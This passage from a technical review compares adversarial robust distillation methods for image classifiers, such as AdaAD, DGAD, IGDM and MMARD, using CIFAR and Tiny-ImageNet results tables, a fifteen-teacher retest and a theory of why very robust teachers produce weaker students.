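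The swap also helps when only the teacher is fooled. In that case the student's prediction is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), and AdaAD would train the student towards "dog". After the swap, the target equals the student's prediction and the loss is zero. However, the search still uses the uncorrected teacher, so it can spend all ten steps reaching an image that teaches the student nothing.

The correction is larger when the teacher is more wrong. A narrow error such as (0.45, 0.46, 0.09) hardly changes, while a confident error such as (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) becomes almost a hard label for "cat". The swap can also distort the teacher's ranking of the other classes. If the teacher gives (0.10, 0.60, 0.30), the new target is (0.60, 0.10, 0.30), which makes "frog" the closest alternative to "cat" although the teacher gave "dog" twice the probability of "frog".

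### Correcting a wrong label or trusting it less

IAD handles the same errors by reducing the teacher's weight, but at the recommended settings the teacher keeps most of it. If the teacher wrongly predicts "dog" and the student does not, the top class in AdaIAD's target is therefore still "dog", whereas swapping always gives the correct class the highest probability.

A third option is to mix the teacher's probabilities with the hard label, as α T + (1 − α) y. For the attacked cat, α = 0.9 gives (0.37, 0.54, 0.09), so "dog" still leads, and "cat" leads only when α is below about 0.77. Park and Min prefer swapping because it has no α to tune. In their test, swapping reached 50.63% AutoAttack accuracy and mixing reached 50.64%. Label smoothing, which ignores the teacher's probabilities, had the highest PGD accuracy of the three, at 56.09%, but the lowest AutoAttack accuracy, at 49.86%.

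Park and Min's ablation separates the three changes. The student is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the teacher is the WideResNet-34-10 with 51.79% AutoAttack accuracy:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AdaAD | 86.75% | 50.06% |
| AdaAD + swaps on attacked images | 87.27% | 50.13% |
| Split only | 86.92% | 50.82% |
| Split + consistency term | 87.19% | 50.52% |
| Split + swaps on attacked images | 87.28% | 50.80% |
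| Split + swaps on clean images | 87.81% | 50.26% |
| Split + both swaps | 87.53% | 50.33% |
| Split + both swaps + consistency term | 87.58% | 50.63% |

The split alone gave the highest AutoAttack accuracy. Swapping raised clean accuracy by up to 0.9 points but did not improve robustness, so the teacher's wrong labels on attacked images did little harm in this experiment. This may be because AdaAD's search rarely produces images that fool the teacher. The consistency term lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.30 points when added to the split and raised it by 0.30 when added to the split and both swaps, but differences this small are probably noise.

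### How much DGAD gains

Park and Min followed AdaAD's training settings and compared DGAD with the results that Huang and colleagues had published:

| Student and dataset | Teacher, AutoAttack | AdaAD, clean | AdaAD, AutoAttack | DGAD, clean | DGAD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.79% | 86.75% | 50.06% | 87.58% | 50.59% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 57.71% | 85.58% | 51.37% | 85.75% | 52.34% |
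| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 51.79% | 86.80% | 47.97% | 87.19% | 49.19% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 57.71% | 83.79% | 47.66% | 85.30% | 51.10% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 30.57% | 62.19% | 26.74% | 63.24% | 27.66% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 30.57% | 61.44% | 25.91% | 62.25% | 26.56% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 15.45% | 47.54% | 17.41% | 47.92% | 17.18% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, self-distillation | 49.34% | 83.13% | 49.61% | 83.26% | 50.54% |

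DGAD has higher clean accuracy in all eight rows and higher AutoAttack accuracy in seven. Its average robustness gain is about one point, or 0.7 without the unusually large gain of 3.44 for MobileNetV2. On Tiny-ImageNet, the paper says that DGAD beats every other method on clean and adversarial images, but AdaAD and ARD have higher AutoAttack accuracy in its table.

Park and Min don't report how much their results vary between seeds. In Lee and Chung's experiments, the standard deviations of AdaAD's runs were at most half a point, and most of Park and Min's gains are larger than that. Differences between implementations are a bigger problem. When others reran AdaAD with a ResNet-18 student, it slightly outperformed DGAD on CIFAR-10 with the stronger teacher (52.47% to 52.34%) and on CIFAR-100 (27.81% to 27.66%). In these two settings, the whole reported gain may come from a weak AdaAD baseline.

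Park and Min also don't compare DGAD with AdaIAD, the natural comparison, which gives the teacher less weight. DGAD beats the figures that Huang and colleagues published for AdaIAD in four of seven settings. It leads by 3.16 and 1.81 points in two settings, both with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, and the methods are within about 0.6 points of each other in the other five. Correcting labels therefore looks no better for robustness than down-weighting them, except perhaps with the smaller network.

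### IGDM: matching how the outputs change

A student can agree with its teacher on an image and still be much less robust if its output changes faster as the pixels change. This rate of change is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. The indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM) trains the student to copy the teacher's gradient as well as its output. Hongsin Lee, Seungju Cho and Changick Kim posted the method in December 2023 and published it at ICLR in 2025 as *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*.

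The method relies on adversarially trained networks being almost linear close to each image. If f is a network's output, g its gradient at x, and δ a small perturbation, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + gᵀδ and f(x − δ) ≈ f(x) − gᵀδ

Subtracting the second from the first gives f(x + δ) − f(x − δ) ≈ 2gᵀδ, so the difference between two outputs reveals the gradient along δ. IGDM adds this term to the outer loss of another method:

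α · D( T(x + δ) − T(x − δ), S(x + δ) − S(x − δ) )

The outputs are raw scores, δ is the perturbation that the inner search found, and D is the KL divergence, although simpler distances work about as well. The weight α grows in proportion to the epoch number.

Each step matches the gradient in only one direction. An image has 3,072 colour values, but a 200-epoch run provides at most 200 directions per image, many of them probably similar. IGDM therefore cannot match the whole gradient, but it covers the directions that attacks use.

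Lee, Cho and Kim tested the linearity assumption by adding random noise of up to 8/255 to images. For three robust CIFAR-100 teachers, the linear formula missed only 1.2% to 1.6% of the total output. The missed part stayed small while they trained a student adversarially, but it kept growing in ordinary training. The test is somewhat easy to pass, since random noise changes a robust network's output much less than an attack does.

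The cat example shows why IGDM needs another loss. The raw score for "cat" exceeds that for "dog" by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The teacher's lead is ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.25 on the clean image and ln(0.30/0.60) = −0.69 on the attacked one, a fall of 1.95. The student's lead also falls by 1.95, from 0.69 to −1.25. Because the attack reduces both leads equally, the gradients already agree for these two classes and IGDM has almost nothing to correct. The student does worse because it started with a smaller lead, and only a loss on the outputs can fix that.

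In 2025, Lee and Chung used a later version of the loss that replaces x − δ with x, so their formula approximates gᵀδ instead of 2gᵀδ. This version is less accurate where the network curves, because the second-order errors no longer cancel, but it avoids running the teacher on x − δ.

### Results with IGDM

These are some of the results for AdaAD with and without IGDM:

| Student and dataset | Teacher, AutoAttack | AdaAD, clean | AdaAD, AutoAttack | With IGDM, clean | With IGDM, AutoAttack |
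|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 56.94% | 84.74% | 52.79% | 84.83% | 54.02% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.73% | 86.59% | 50.86% | 86.10% | 51.29% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 56.94% | 84.24% | 51.36% | 84.27% | 52.15% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 67.31% | 84.51% | 46.56% | 84.75% | 48.34% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 30.57% | 63.34% | 27.81% | 63.44% | 28.87% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 38.83% | 64.43% | 28.06% | 64.44% | 30.32% |
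| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 30.57% | 61.43% | 25.03% | 61.57% | 27.65% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 38.83% | 61.89% | 23.80% | 61.43% | 27.43% |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 21.78% | 51.54% | 20.60% | 51.21% | 21.17% |

IGDM raised AdaAD's AutoAttack accuracy in all fourteen combinations of student, teacher and dataset that Lee, Cho and Kim tested. The gains ranged from 0.43 to 3.63 points and averaged 2.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.7 points in every combination, so IGDM improved robustness without the usual trade-off in clean accuracy.

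IGDM also improved every other method tested. With the 38.83% teacher and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100, it raised ARD from 24.77% to 28.79% and plain adversarial training from 18.86% to 29.16%, which is higher than AdaAD reached without IGDM. Part of the gain for plain adversarial training probably comes from reduced robust overfitting, because 18.86% is well below the figures that other groups report for this network at its best checkpoint.

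Lee, Cho and Kim tuned α separately for each setting, which could inflate the results, but the sensitivity test suggests that the choice of α matters little. With ARD, every α from 40 to 300 gave between 28.36% and 28.79%.

IGDM's gain over AdaAD is also larger than seed-to-seed variation. Lee and Chung ran both methods with three random seeds in six settings, using much more robust teachers. IGDM beat AdaAD in all six by 0.39 to 2.88 points, and each lead was greater than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations. However, the 1.66-point gain on CIFAR-100 came with a 2.21-point loss in clean accuracy.

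Two ablations support the idea that the teacher's output differences carry useful information. Both used ARD, the 38.83% teacher and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100. The first matched the student's gradients directly to the teacher's. It reached at most 25.33%, and a large weight on the gradient-matching term harmed both clean accuracy and robustness. Lee, Cho and Kim suggest that raw gradients are too much like pixel patterns for a network to copy easily.

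The second ablation set the teacher's difference to zero, which trains the student to change its output as little as possible. AutoAttack accuracy peaked at 25.98%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 52.21%. Adding a constant TRADES consistency term to ARD worked about as well. At its lowest weight, it gave 25.95% AutoAttack accuracy and 57.86% clean accuracy, compared with 25.15% and 59.92% for IAD in the same setting. IAD's per-image weighting again looks like one point on the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

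The evidence that IGDM improves robustness is stronger than the evidence that gradient matching explains the improvement. IGDM did bring the student's gradients closer to the teacher's, but closer gradients do not always mean more robustness. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, AdaAD students matched the teacher's gradients better than RSLAD students did for all three teachers, yet they were less robust.

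### The cost of the teacher in the inner search

Running the teacher at every step of the search makes AdaAD slow. Lee, Cho and Kim timed their CIFAR-100 test of a student-only attack, which used a ResNet-18 student, and repeated it with IGDM. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy and minutes per epoch:

| Teacher, AutoAttack | AdaAD | AdaAD, student-only search | AdaAD + IGDM | AdaAD + IGDM, student-only search |
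|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.83% | 28.06%, 10.6 min | 25.62%, 2.3 min | 30.32%, 11.2 min | 29.34%, 3.4 min |
| 30.57% | 27.81%, 12.1 min | 26.57%, 2.4 min | 28.87%, 13.3 min | 28.12%, 3.6 min |
| 39.18% | 26.89%, 10.9 min | 23.37%, 2.3 min | 29.22%, 11.3 min | 28.94%, 3.4 min |

Removing the teacher from the attack search makes AdaAD almost five times faster but lowers its robustness by 1.2 to 3.5 points. With IGDM, removing the teacher lowers robustness by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. The faster version with IGDM is more robust than full AdaAD with all three teachers. It also uses 35% to 45% less memory and takes about a third of the time, or about 11 hours instead of 35 for 200 epochs with the first teacher.

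Lee and Chung found another way to reduce computation. They compute the teacher's scores and one gradient on the clean image, then use the linear formula to estimate how the correct class's score changes during the search. The teacher needs only one backward pass instead of ten. This made the search almost four times faster than AdaAD's, with comparable robustness.

### Other changes to the search

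A ten-step attack passes through nine intermediate images that most methods discard. In *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples* (CVPR 2024), Dong, Koniusz and colleagues train the student to match the teacher on those images too. They give more weight to later steps and to images where the student's probability for the correct class is far from the teacher's probability for that class on the clean image. They also use attacks that push images towards chosen wrong classes.

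With a WideResNet-34 teacher at 52.55% on CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18 student reached 84.48% clean accuracy and 52.24% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 83.12% and 51.19% for RSLAD. The intermediate images alone raised AutoAttack accuracy from 50.66% to 51.70% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.35 points. Dong and colleagues did not compare their method with AdaAD.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MMARD*, argue that training images should lie close to the teacher's decision boundary, where its output is most informative about how it separates the classes. Their search maximises KL(T(x̃) ‖ S(x̃)), exactly as AdaAD's does, although they neither cite AdaAD nor test against it. This maximises disagreement between teacher and student, so the image it finds need not be near the boundary.

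MMARD adds a term to AdaAD's outer loss. The term treats the correct label, the prediction on the clean image and the prediction on the attacked image as the corners of a triangle, and trains the student to match the teacher's angle at the label. In the cat example, the cosine of that angle is 0.980 for the teacher and 0.992 for the student. This difference adds less than 0.0001 to the loss, while the KL term is about 0.03.

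Wang and colleagues used the same teachers as Zi and colleagues, at 53.08% on CIFAR-10 and 30.03% on CIFAR-100, and trained for 300 epochs:

| Student and dataset | RSLAD, clean | RSLAD, AutoAttack | MMARD, clean | MMARD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.38% | 51.49% | 84.63% | 52.50% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 83.40% | 50.17% | 84.26% | 51.15% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 57.74% | 26.70% | 58.42% | 27.21% |
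| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 58.97% | 26.12% | 58.56% | 26.53% |

MMARD without the angle term is the same method as AdaAD, so the ablation provides the missing comparison. That version reached 84.06% clean and 52.05% AutoAttack accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The angle term added 0.45 points, and doubling its weight lowered the result to 51.86%. Wang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between seeds, and a gain this small could be chance.

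They also put the search into three older methods and left the outer losses unchanged, again with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Original search, clean | Original search, AutoAttack | New search, clean | New search, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 83.93% | 49.19% | 85.79% | 49.78% |
| IAD | 83.24% | 49.10% | 85.45% | 49.46% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% | 84.38% | 51.71% |

The new search mostly improves clean accuracy, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, while AutoAttack accuracy rises by 0.2 to 0.6. The ARD and RSLAD baselines are identical to the figures Zi and colleagues published in 2021, so the smaller gains may reflect differences between implementations. Wang and colleagues credit the correct labels for the high clean accuracy of ARD and IAD, but ARD with the new search uses no labels at their setting of α = 1. A more likely reason is that images chosen for disagreement are often less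 adversarial, so they interfere less with learning the clean images.

The search improves robustness less for these three methods, whose target is mainly the fixed T(x), than for AdaAD, whose target changes with the image.

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students for 50 epochs with four CIFAR-10 teachers, whose robust accuracy ranged from 51.53% for a ResNet-18 to 57.48% for a WideResNet-70-16. With RSLAD, the students' AutoAttack accuracy fell from 45.46% with the smallest teacher to 40.14% with the largest. With MMARD, it stayed between 47.02% and 47.76%. The largest teacher was six points more robust than the smallest, but its MMARD student was only 0.4 points more robust than the smallest teacher's.

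## How the gains held up with fifteen teachers (2025)

Most of the gains described so far come from tests with one or two teachers, and the inventors of each new method usually ran the older methods themselves for comparison. In December 2025, Lee and Chung tested six methods with the same fifteen teachers and the same student. They published a revised version in 2026.

All fifteen teachers are public CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with AutoAttack accuracy from 55.54% to 73.71% and 11 million to 366 million weights. The student is always a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs on the 50,000 real images. The inner search takes ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. Five of the methods are ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM (added to AdaAD). The sixth is AKD (a different method from AKD²), which Javier Maroto and colleagues introduced in 2022 and which trains the student on a mixture of the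 correct label and the teacher's output.

Without a teacher, the same student reached 40.85% with plain adversarial training and 46.46% with TRADES. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent and lists the teachers by first author, as RobustBench does. The Chen and Huang listed did not invent AKD² and AdaAD. WRN stands for WideResNet.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | ARD | IAD | RSLAD | AKD | AdaAD | IGDM |
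|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson 2024, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 41.94 | 41.83 | 44.07 | 41.73 | 44.68 | 44.75 |
| Bartoldson 2024, WRN-82-8 | 71.59 | 44.93 | 45.07 | 47.59 | 44.02 | 48.63 | 48.80 |
| Wang 2023, WRN-70-16 | 70.69 | 44.59 | 44.75 | 47.38 | 44.53 | 48.47 | 48.66 |
| Cui 2023, WRN-28-10 | 67.73 | 46.16 | 46.20 | 49.07 | 45.87 | 50.50 | 50.79 |
| Gowal 2020, WRN-70-16 | 65.87 | 45.88 | 46.84 | 48.89 | 45.82 | 50.82 | 50.82 |
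| Rebuffi 2021, WRN-70-16 | 64.20 | 47.75 | 47.95 | 50.94 | 48.11 | 52.14 | 52.28 |
| Gowal 2021, WRN-28-10 | 63.38 | 40.94 | 40.85 | 41.08 | 41.13 | 43.01 | 44.26 |
| Huang 2021, WRN-34-R | 62.54 | 46.00 | 45.81 | 49.09 | 45.26 | 49.20 | 49.26 |
| Dai 2021, WRN-28-10 | 61.55 | 40.64 | 40.52 | 42.28 | 40.61 | 42.87 | 43.92 |
| Sridhar 2021, WRN-34-15 | 60.41 | 47.72 | 46.89 | 49.89 | 46.29 | 51.50 | 52.26 |
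| Carmon 2019, WRN-28-10 | 59.53 | 46.16 | 45.94 | 49.56 | 46.56 | 51.26 | 51.53 |
| Gowal 2021, PreActResNet-18 | 58.50 | 44.12 | 43.62 | 46.61 | 44.41 | 49.51 | 50.46 |
| Chen 2021, WRN-34-20 | 57.71 | 48.78 | 48.67 | 50.58 | 49.03 | 52.43 | 52.55 |
| Chen 2021, WRN-34-10 | 56.94 | 50.82 | 50.55 | 52.21 | 50.95 | 53.24 | 53.45 |
| Sehwag 2021, ResNet-18 | 55.54 | 42.30 | 42.28 | 45.33 | 43.65 | 48.95 | 49.69 |
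| Average | 63.33 | 45.25 | 45.18 | 47.64 | 45.20 | 49.15 | 49.57 |
| Students below TRADES | | 11 | 10 | 4 | 11 | 3 | 3 |

### Which leads survived

IAD's lead over ARD disappeared. IAD did better than ARD with 5 of the 15 teachers and worse with 10, and was 0.06 points worse on average, with a standard error of about 0.1 points. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, IAD-I had beaten ARD in all ten settings, by an average of 0.59 points, and a lead of that size would have shown up here.

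One reason is that these teachers made few mistakes for IAD to correct. Lee and Chung checked two of them, Bartoldson's WideResNet-94-16 and Gowal's WideResNet-28-10, and found that they classified about 99% of the student-crafted training examples correctly. IAD's trust weight therefore stays close to 1 for nearly every image, which makes the method almost identical to ARD. Zhu and colleagues had used much weaker teachers, so their gains may have been real, but the retest shows that they do not carry over to the teachers people would now choose.

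AdaAD still beat RSLAD with all fifteen teachers, by 0.11 to 3.62 points and by 1.5 on average. However, Lee and Chung ran RSLAD in the same shortened form as Huang and colleagues did, for 200 epochs and without its clean term.

IGDM improved on AdaAD with fourteen of the fifteen teachers and matched it with the other, but the average gain was 0.42 points, less than half the average its inventors reported on CIFAR-10.

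ARD, IAD and AKD use the teacher differently in the outer loss, but their averages are within 0.07 points of each other. All three search for adversarial examples with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The three methods that use the teacher's output in the search did better. RSLAD beat ARD with every teacher, by 2.4 points on average. In Lee and Chung's version, the two have the same outer loss, except perhaps for the temperature, so nearly all of that gain must come from the search. Zi and colleagues had measured a gain of only 0.65 points from changing ARD's search alone.

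### The teacher mattered more than the method

AdaAD students range from 42.87% to 53.24%, depending on the teacher, while the six methods' averages across teachers range only from 45.18% to 49.57%. In a standard split of the table's variance, the teacher accounts for about 68% and the method for 29%. The remaining 3% depends on the particular pairing, so a teacher that works well with one method nearly always works well with the others. Chen's WideResNet-34-10 produced the best student with all six methods. Even ARD with that teacher matches or beats AdaAD with ten of the fifteen teachers.

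Robustness is a poor guide to choosing a teacher. The strongest teacher, at 73.71%, produced an AdaAD student with 44.68%, which is 29 points below the teacher and below TRADES. The best student came from the second-weakest teacher, at 56.94%. The more robust teacher produced the more robust AdaAD student in only 35 of the 105 possible pairs of teachers. The correlation between teacher and student accuracy is −0.36, which could be chance with only fifteen teachers, but it doesn't support the idea that a stronger teacher helps.

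This contradicts Huang and colleagues' 2023 claim, based on only two CIFAR-10 teachers, that AdaAD avoids robust saturation. The stronger of those teachers, the WideResNet-34-20 at 57.71%, is also among the fifteen. Lee and Chung got a student 0.81 points better from a smaller, slightly weaker model in the same family.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 paper by the same two researchers, extends the test by adding four teachers to the original fifteen. Neither a teacher's clean accuracy nor its AutoAttack accuracy usefully predicted its student's robustness.

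### Why network size does not explain the pattern

Zi and colleagues had suggested that the largest teachers are too complex for a small student to copy, but size can't be the whole explanation, because teachers of the same size produced very different students. Four of the fifteen teachers are WideResNet-28-10s with about 36 million weights, and their AdaAD students scored 42.87%, 43.01%, 50.50% and 51.26%. That spread of 8.4 points is most of the range in the whole table.

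Very large teachers can also work well. The three WideResNet-70-16s have 267 million weights, about 24 times as many as the student, and their AdaAD students averaged 50.48%. The two smallest teachers are about the same size as the student, but their students averaged 49.23% and were 9.0 and 6.6 points less robust than their teachers. A likely cause is that these teachers learned from 100 million and 10 million synthetic images, while the students saw only the 50,000 real ones.

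Size still seems to matter when the training recipe stays the same. The table includes two network sizes for each of three recipes, Bartoldson's, Chen's and Gowal's from 2021. For every recipe, the larger network was the more robust teacher but produced the less robust student with all six methods. With AdaAD, the larger teacher's student was less robust by 3.95 points for Bartoldson's recipe, 0.81 for Chen's and 6.50 for Gowal's. So size may contribute to the failures, perhaps because a larger network trained in the same way becomes more certain about its training images.

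### Last epoch or best epoch

Lee and Chung do not say which checkpoint they use for the fifteen-teacher comparison, but it is almost certainly the last. Their plain adversarial training scores 40.85%, while the same kind of network scored 47.69% at Huang and colleagues' best checkpoint.

The 2026 paper provides a second check because it reports both last-epoch results and the drop from the peak. One of its teachers is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with Gowal's 2021 recipe. The RSLAD student of that teacher peaked at about 47.7% under PGD-20 and ended at 40.26%. In the retest, the RSLAD student of Gowal's WideResNet-28-10 scored 42.03% under the same attack, much closer to the other student's last-epoch result than to its peak.

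The choice of checkpoint matters because robust overfitting is much worse with some teachers than with others. The next table shows PGD-20 accuracy for ResNet-18 students in the 2026 paper. The peak is the last-epoch figure plus the reported drop, assuming both refer to the same attack.

| Method | Gowal's WRN-70-16 (66.10%), last epoch | Same, peak | Chen's WRN-34-20 (57.71%), last epoch | Same, peak |
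|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 41.51% | 49.55% | 54.14% | 54.54% |
| IAD | 42.01% | 49.63% | 52.90% | 53.61% |
| RSLAD | 40.26% | 47.68% | 54.30% | 54.61% |
| AdaAD | 42.20% | 50.23% | 56.41% | 56.91% |
| IGDM | 46.33% | 51.39% | 57.09% | 57.80% |
| Average | 42.46% | 49.69% | 54.97% | 55.50% |

Early stopping cuts the average gap between the two teachers from 12.5 points to 5.8. The weaker teacher still gives the better student with every method, but more than half of its advantage comes from avoiding the late decline. The late decline also seems to explain most of the strongest teacher's shortfall in the retest. Its RSLAD student ended at 47.17% under PGD-20, 7.5 points behind the RSLAD student of Chen's WideResNet-34-20. Lee and Chung report that the first student dropped 5.44 points from its peak. The second would have lost only about 0.3, so the two would have been about 2.4 points apart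 at their peaks. The broad ranking of the teachers would therefore probably survive early stopping, but the failures would be considerably smaller.

The counts of students below TRADES are the least secure result, because TRADES overfits too. It scores 46.46% in the retest, but Zi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both measured about 49.2% for a ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint. Early stopping would therefore raise the TRADES score by almost three points. It would raise the students of the worst teachers by more than that and the students of the best teachers hardly at all, so the counts can't be recomputed from the published figures.

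In the table above, IAD's peak result is 0.08 points ahead of ARD's with one teacher and 0.93 points behind with the other. AdaAD's peak result is still ahead of RSLAD's, by 2.55 and 2.30 points.

Lee and Chung also reran the methods with stochastic weight averaging, which reduces overfitting without the need to pick an epoch, using Gowal's WideResNet-28-10 as the teacher. AutoAttack accuracy rose to 46.12% for ARD, 46.10% for IAD, 46.60% for RSLAD and 46.19% for AdaAD. AdaAD went from 2.70 points ahead of RSLAD to 0.41 behind, though its clean accuracy was still higher, at 86.11% against 84.74%. With this teacher, AdaAD's robustness advantage came mostly from overfitting less. IGDM still led the best of the other methods by about 1.6 points.

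### Repeated runs and harder datasets

The fifteen-teacher table appears to show single runs. Lee and Chung repeated the experiment with three random seeds for two of the teachers, and added a MobileNetV2 student and the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet datasets. The table for these experiments gives the mean AutoAttack accuracy and standard deviation, in per cent.

| Student and dataset | Teacher's accuracy | TRADES | ARD | IAD | RSLAD | AdaAD |
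|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 46.46 ± 0.57 | 41.66 ± 0.53 | 41.80 ± 0.15 | 44.42 ± 0.34 | 44.55 ± 0.17 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 63.38 | 46.46 ± 0.57 | 40.79 ± 0.40 | 40.70 ± 0.10 | 40.57 ± 0.38 | 43.27 ± 0.18 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 46.50 ± 0.14 | 41.24 ± 0.09 | 41.35 ± 0.05 | 42.56 ± 0.60 | 43.01 ± 0.11 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 63.38 | 46.50 ± 0.14 | 41.47 ± 0.17 | 41.51 ± 0.03 | 41.78 ± 0.16 | 41.95 ± 0.49 |
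| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 22.32 ± 0.14 | 20.84 ± 0.12 | 21.00 ± 0.14 | 22.66 ± 0.19 | 23.15 ± 0.30 |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 31.30 | 13.33 ± 0.29 | 19.90 ± 0.10 | 20.56 ± 0.30 | 21.42 ± 0.13 | 22.11 ± 0.05 |

On CIFAR-10, IAD and ARD are indistinguishable in all four rows. On CIFAR-100, IAD is 0.16 points ahead, which is within the noise, and its clean accuracy is 0.54 points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, IAD's lead of 0.66 points is larger than the two standard deviations combined, but its clean accuracy is 1.94 points lower. This lead could be a real benefit of partial trust or just the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

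AdaAD is ahead of RSLAD in all six rows, but only two of the leads clearly exceed the noise: 2.70 points with the 63.38% teacher and ResNet-18, and 0.69 points on Tiny-ImageNet. With the strongest teacher and ResNet-18, the single-run lead of 0.61 points shrinks to 0.13. Its lead in clean accuracy is steadier, between 0.8 and 4.1 points in every row.

Distillation also compares better with TRADES on the harder datasets. With the two CIFAR-10 teachers here, TRADES beats all four distillation methods, and on CIFAR-100 it beats ARD and IAD. On Tiny-ImageNet, the weakest distilled student is 6.6 points more robust than TRADES and has much higher clean accuracy. All of these teachers were far more robust than the student, so it is hard to predict when a strong teacher will help.

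### Comparisons by other groups

Other groups' comparisons, which use the best checkpoints, give conflicting results for IAD. In Huang and colleagues' 2023 results, IAD beat ARD in five of seven settings and by 0.93 points on average. That average depends heavily on one pairing, MobileNetV2 with the stronger CIFAR-10 teacher, where ARD did unusually badly and IAD led by 3.07 points. For ResNet-18 with the same teacher, IAD led by 1.78 points in 2023 but trailed by 0.11 in Lee and Chung's retest.

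In Wang and colleagues' results, IAD trails ARD with ResNet-18 by 0.09 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on CIFAR-100. With MobileNetV2, IAD is ahead by 0.06 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on CIFAR-100. IAD's clean accuracy is 0.7 to 3.7 points lower in all four cases. The ARD figures date from 2021, so the IAD figures may be equally old and probably should not count as a new test.

The best evidence on AdaAD from Wang and colleagues is their ablation without the angle term, which beat RSLAD by 0.56 points when RSLAD used its original loss and trained for 300 epochs. That lead is about a third of the average lead in the retest, which suggests that a well-trained RSLAD closes much of the gap.

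## A theory of why robust teachers fail (2026)

Lee and Chung's fifteen-teacher retest showed that a very robust teacher can produce a poor student. They first attributed this to harmful teachers staying confident on most of the student's adversarial examples, but later described that confidence as a symptom rather than a cause. Their ICML 2026 paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, instead attributes the failure to training images that are too hard for a small network to classify robustly. In their account, a teacher that is confident about those images makes the student memorise them, while a teacher that is unsure lets the student ignore them. Memorising them makes the student easier to attack on other images.

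### Images that no network learns

Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each of four designs on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds per method. The methods were plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of four teachers. They took each network at the epoch where its robust test accuracy peaked, before robust overfitting set in, and attacked every training image with PGD-10. They call an image robustly unlearnable for a design if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classified it correctly.

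| Network | Unlearnable images (of 50,000) | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The last row also appears unchanged in the CIFAR-100 results, so one of the two is probably a copying error. For ResNet-18, 6,867 CIFAR-100 images are unlearnable. On Tiny-ImageNet, all 30 PreActResNet-18 networks failed on 25,391 of the 100,000 training images.

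The methods consistently misclassify many of the same images. With ResNet-18, each method's networks consistently misclassified between 7,511 and 10,464 images, and 5,217 of these were common to all six methods.

Lee and Chung infer that the images are not corrupt, since larger networks learn most of them, and that small networks cannot represent the features needed to classify them robustly. That is plausible for the small networks, but architecture alone cannot explain the results for the large ones, because the training method also has a large effect. WideResNet-34-10 consistently misclassified 2,608 training images after plain adversarial training and 9,682 after distillation from Chen's WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks may have started to memorise some of the images they appear to learn.

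A test with random labels gives better evidence of how these images affect a student. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images, which it could only have done by memorising them, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images greatly reduced robust test accuracy. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore seem to be of almost no use to this network. The name "unlearnable" is slightly misleading, since the network does eventually fit these images, but what it learns from them does not carry over to new ones.

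Lee and Chung also compared each network's predictions on test images at its best and last epochs. With plain adversarial training, 10.21% of test images were robust under PGD-20 at the best epoch but not at the last, and 3.30% were robust at the last but not at the best. With TRADES, the figures were 7.32% and 3.72%. Without an attack, the final networks still correctly classified over 95% of the images that had lost robustness. Robust overfitting therefore moves the decision boundary closer to these images, though the network can still recognise most of them.

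### The model

To explain this pattern, Lee and Chung analyse a much simpler problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input X consists of P patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. One patch contains the signal and the rest contain random noise. The signal uses one of two robust features, which are perpendicular directions u and v:

- Learnable input: signal patch = α y u
- Unlearnable input: signal patch = α y v

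The signal's strength α is larger than the perturbation budget ε, so an attacker can weaken it to α − ε but cannot reverse it.

The student is a two-layer network with weight vectors w₁ to wₘ, called filters. Its output is a single score, whose sign is the predicted class:

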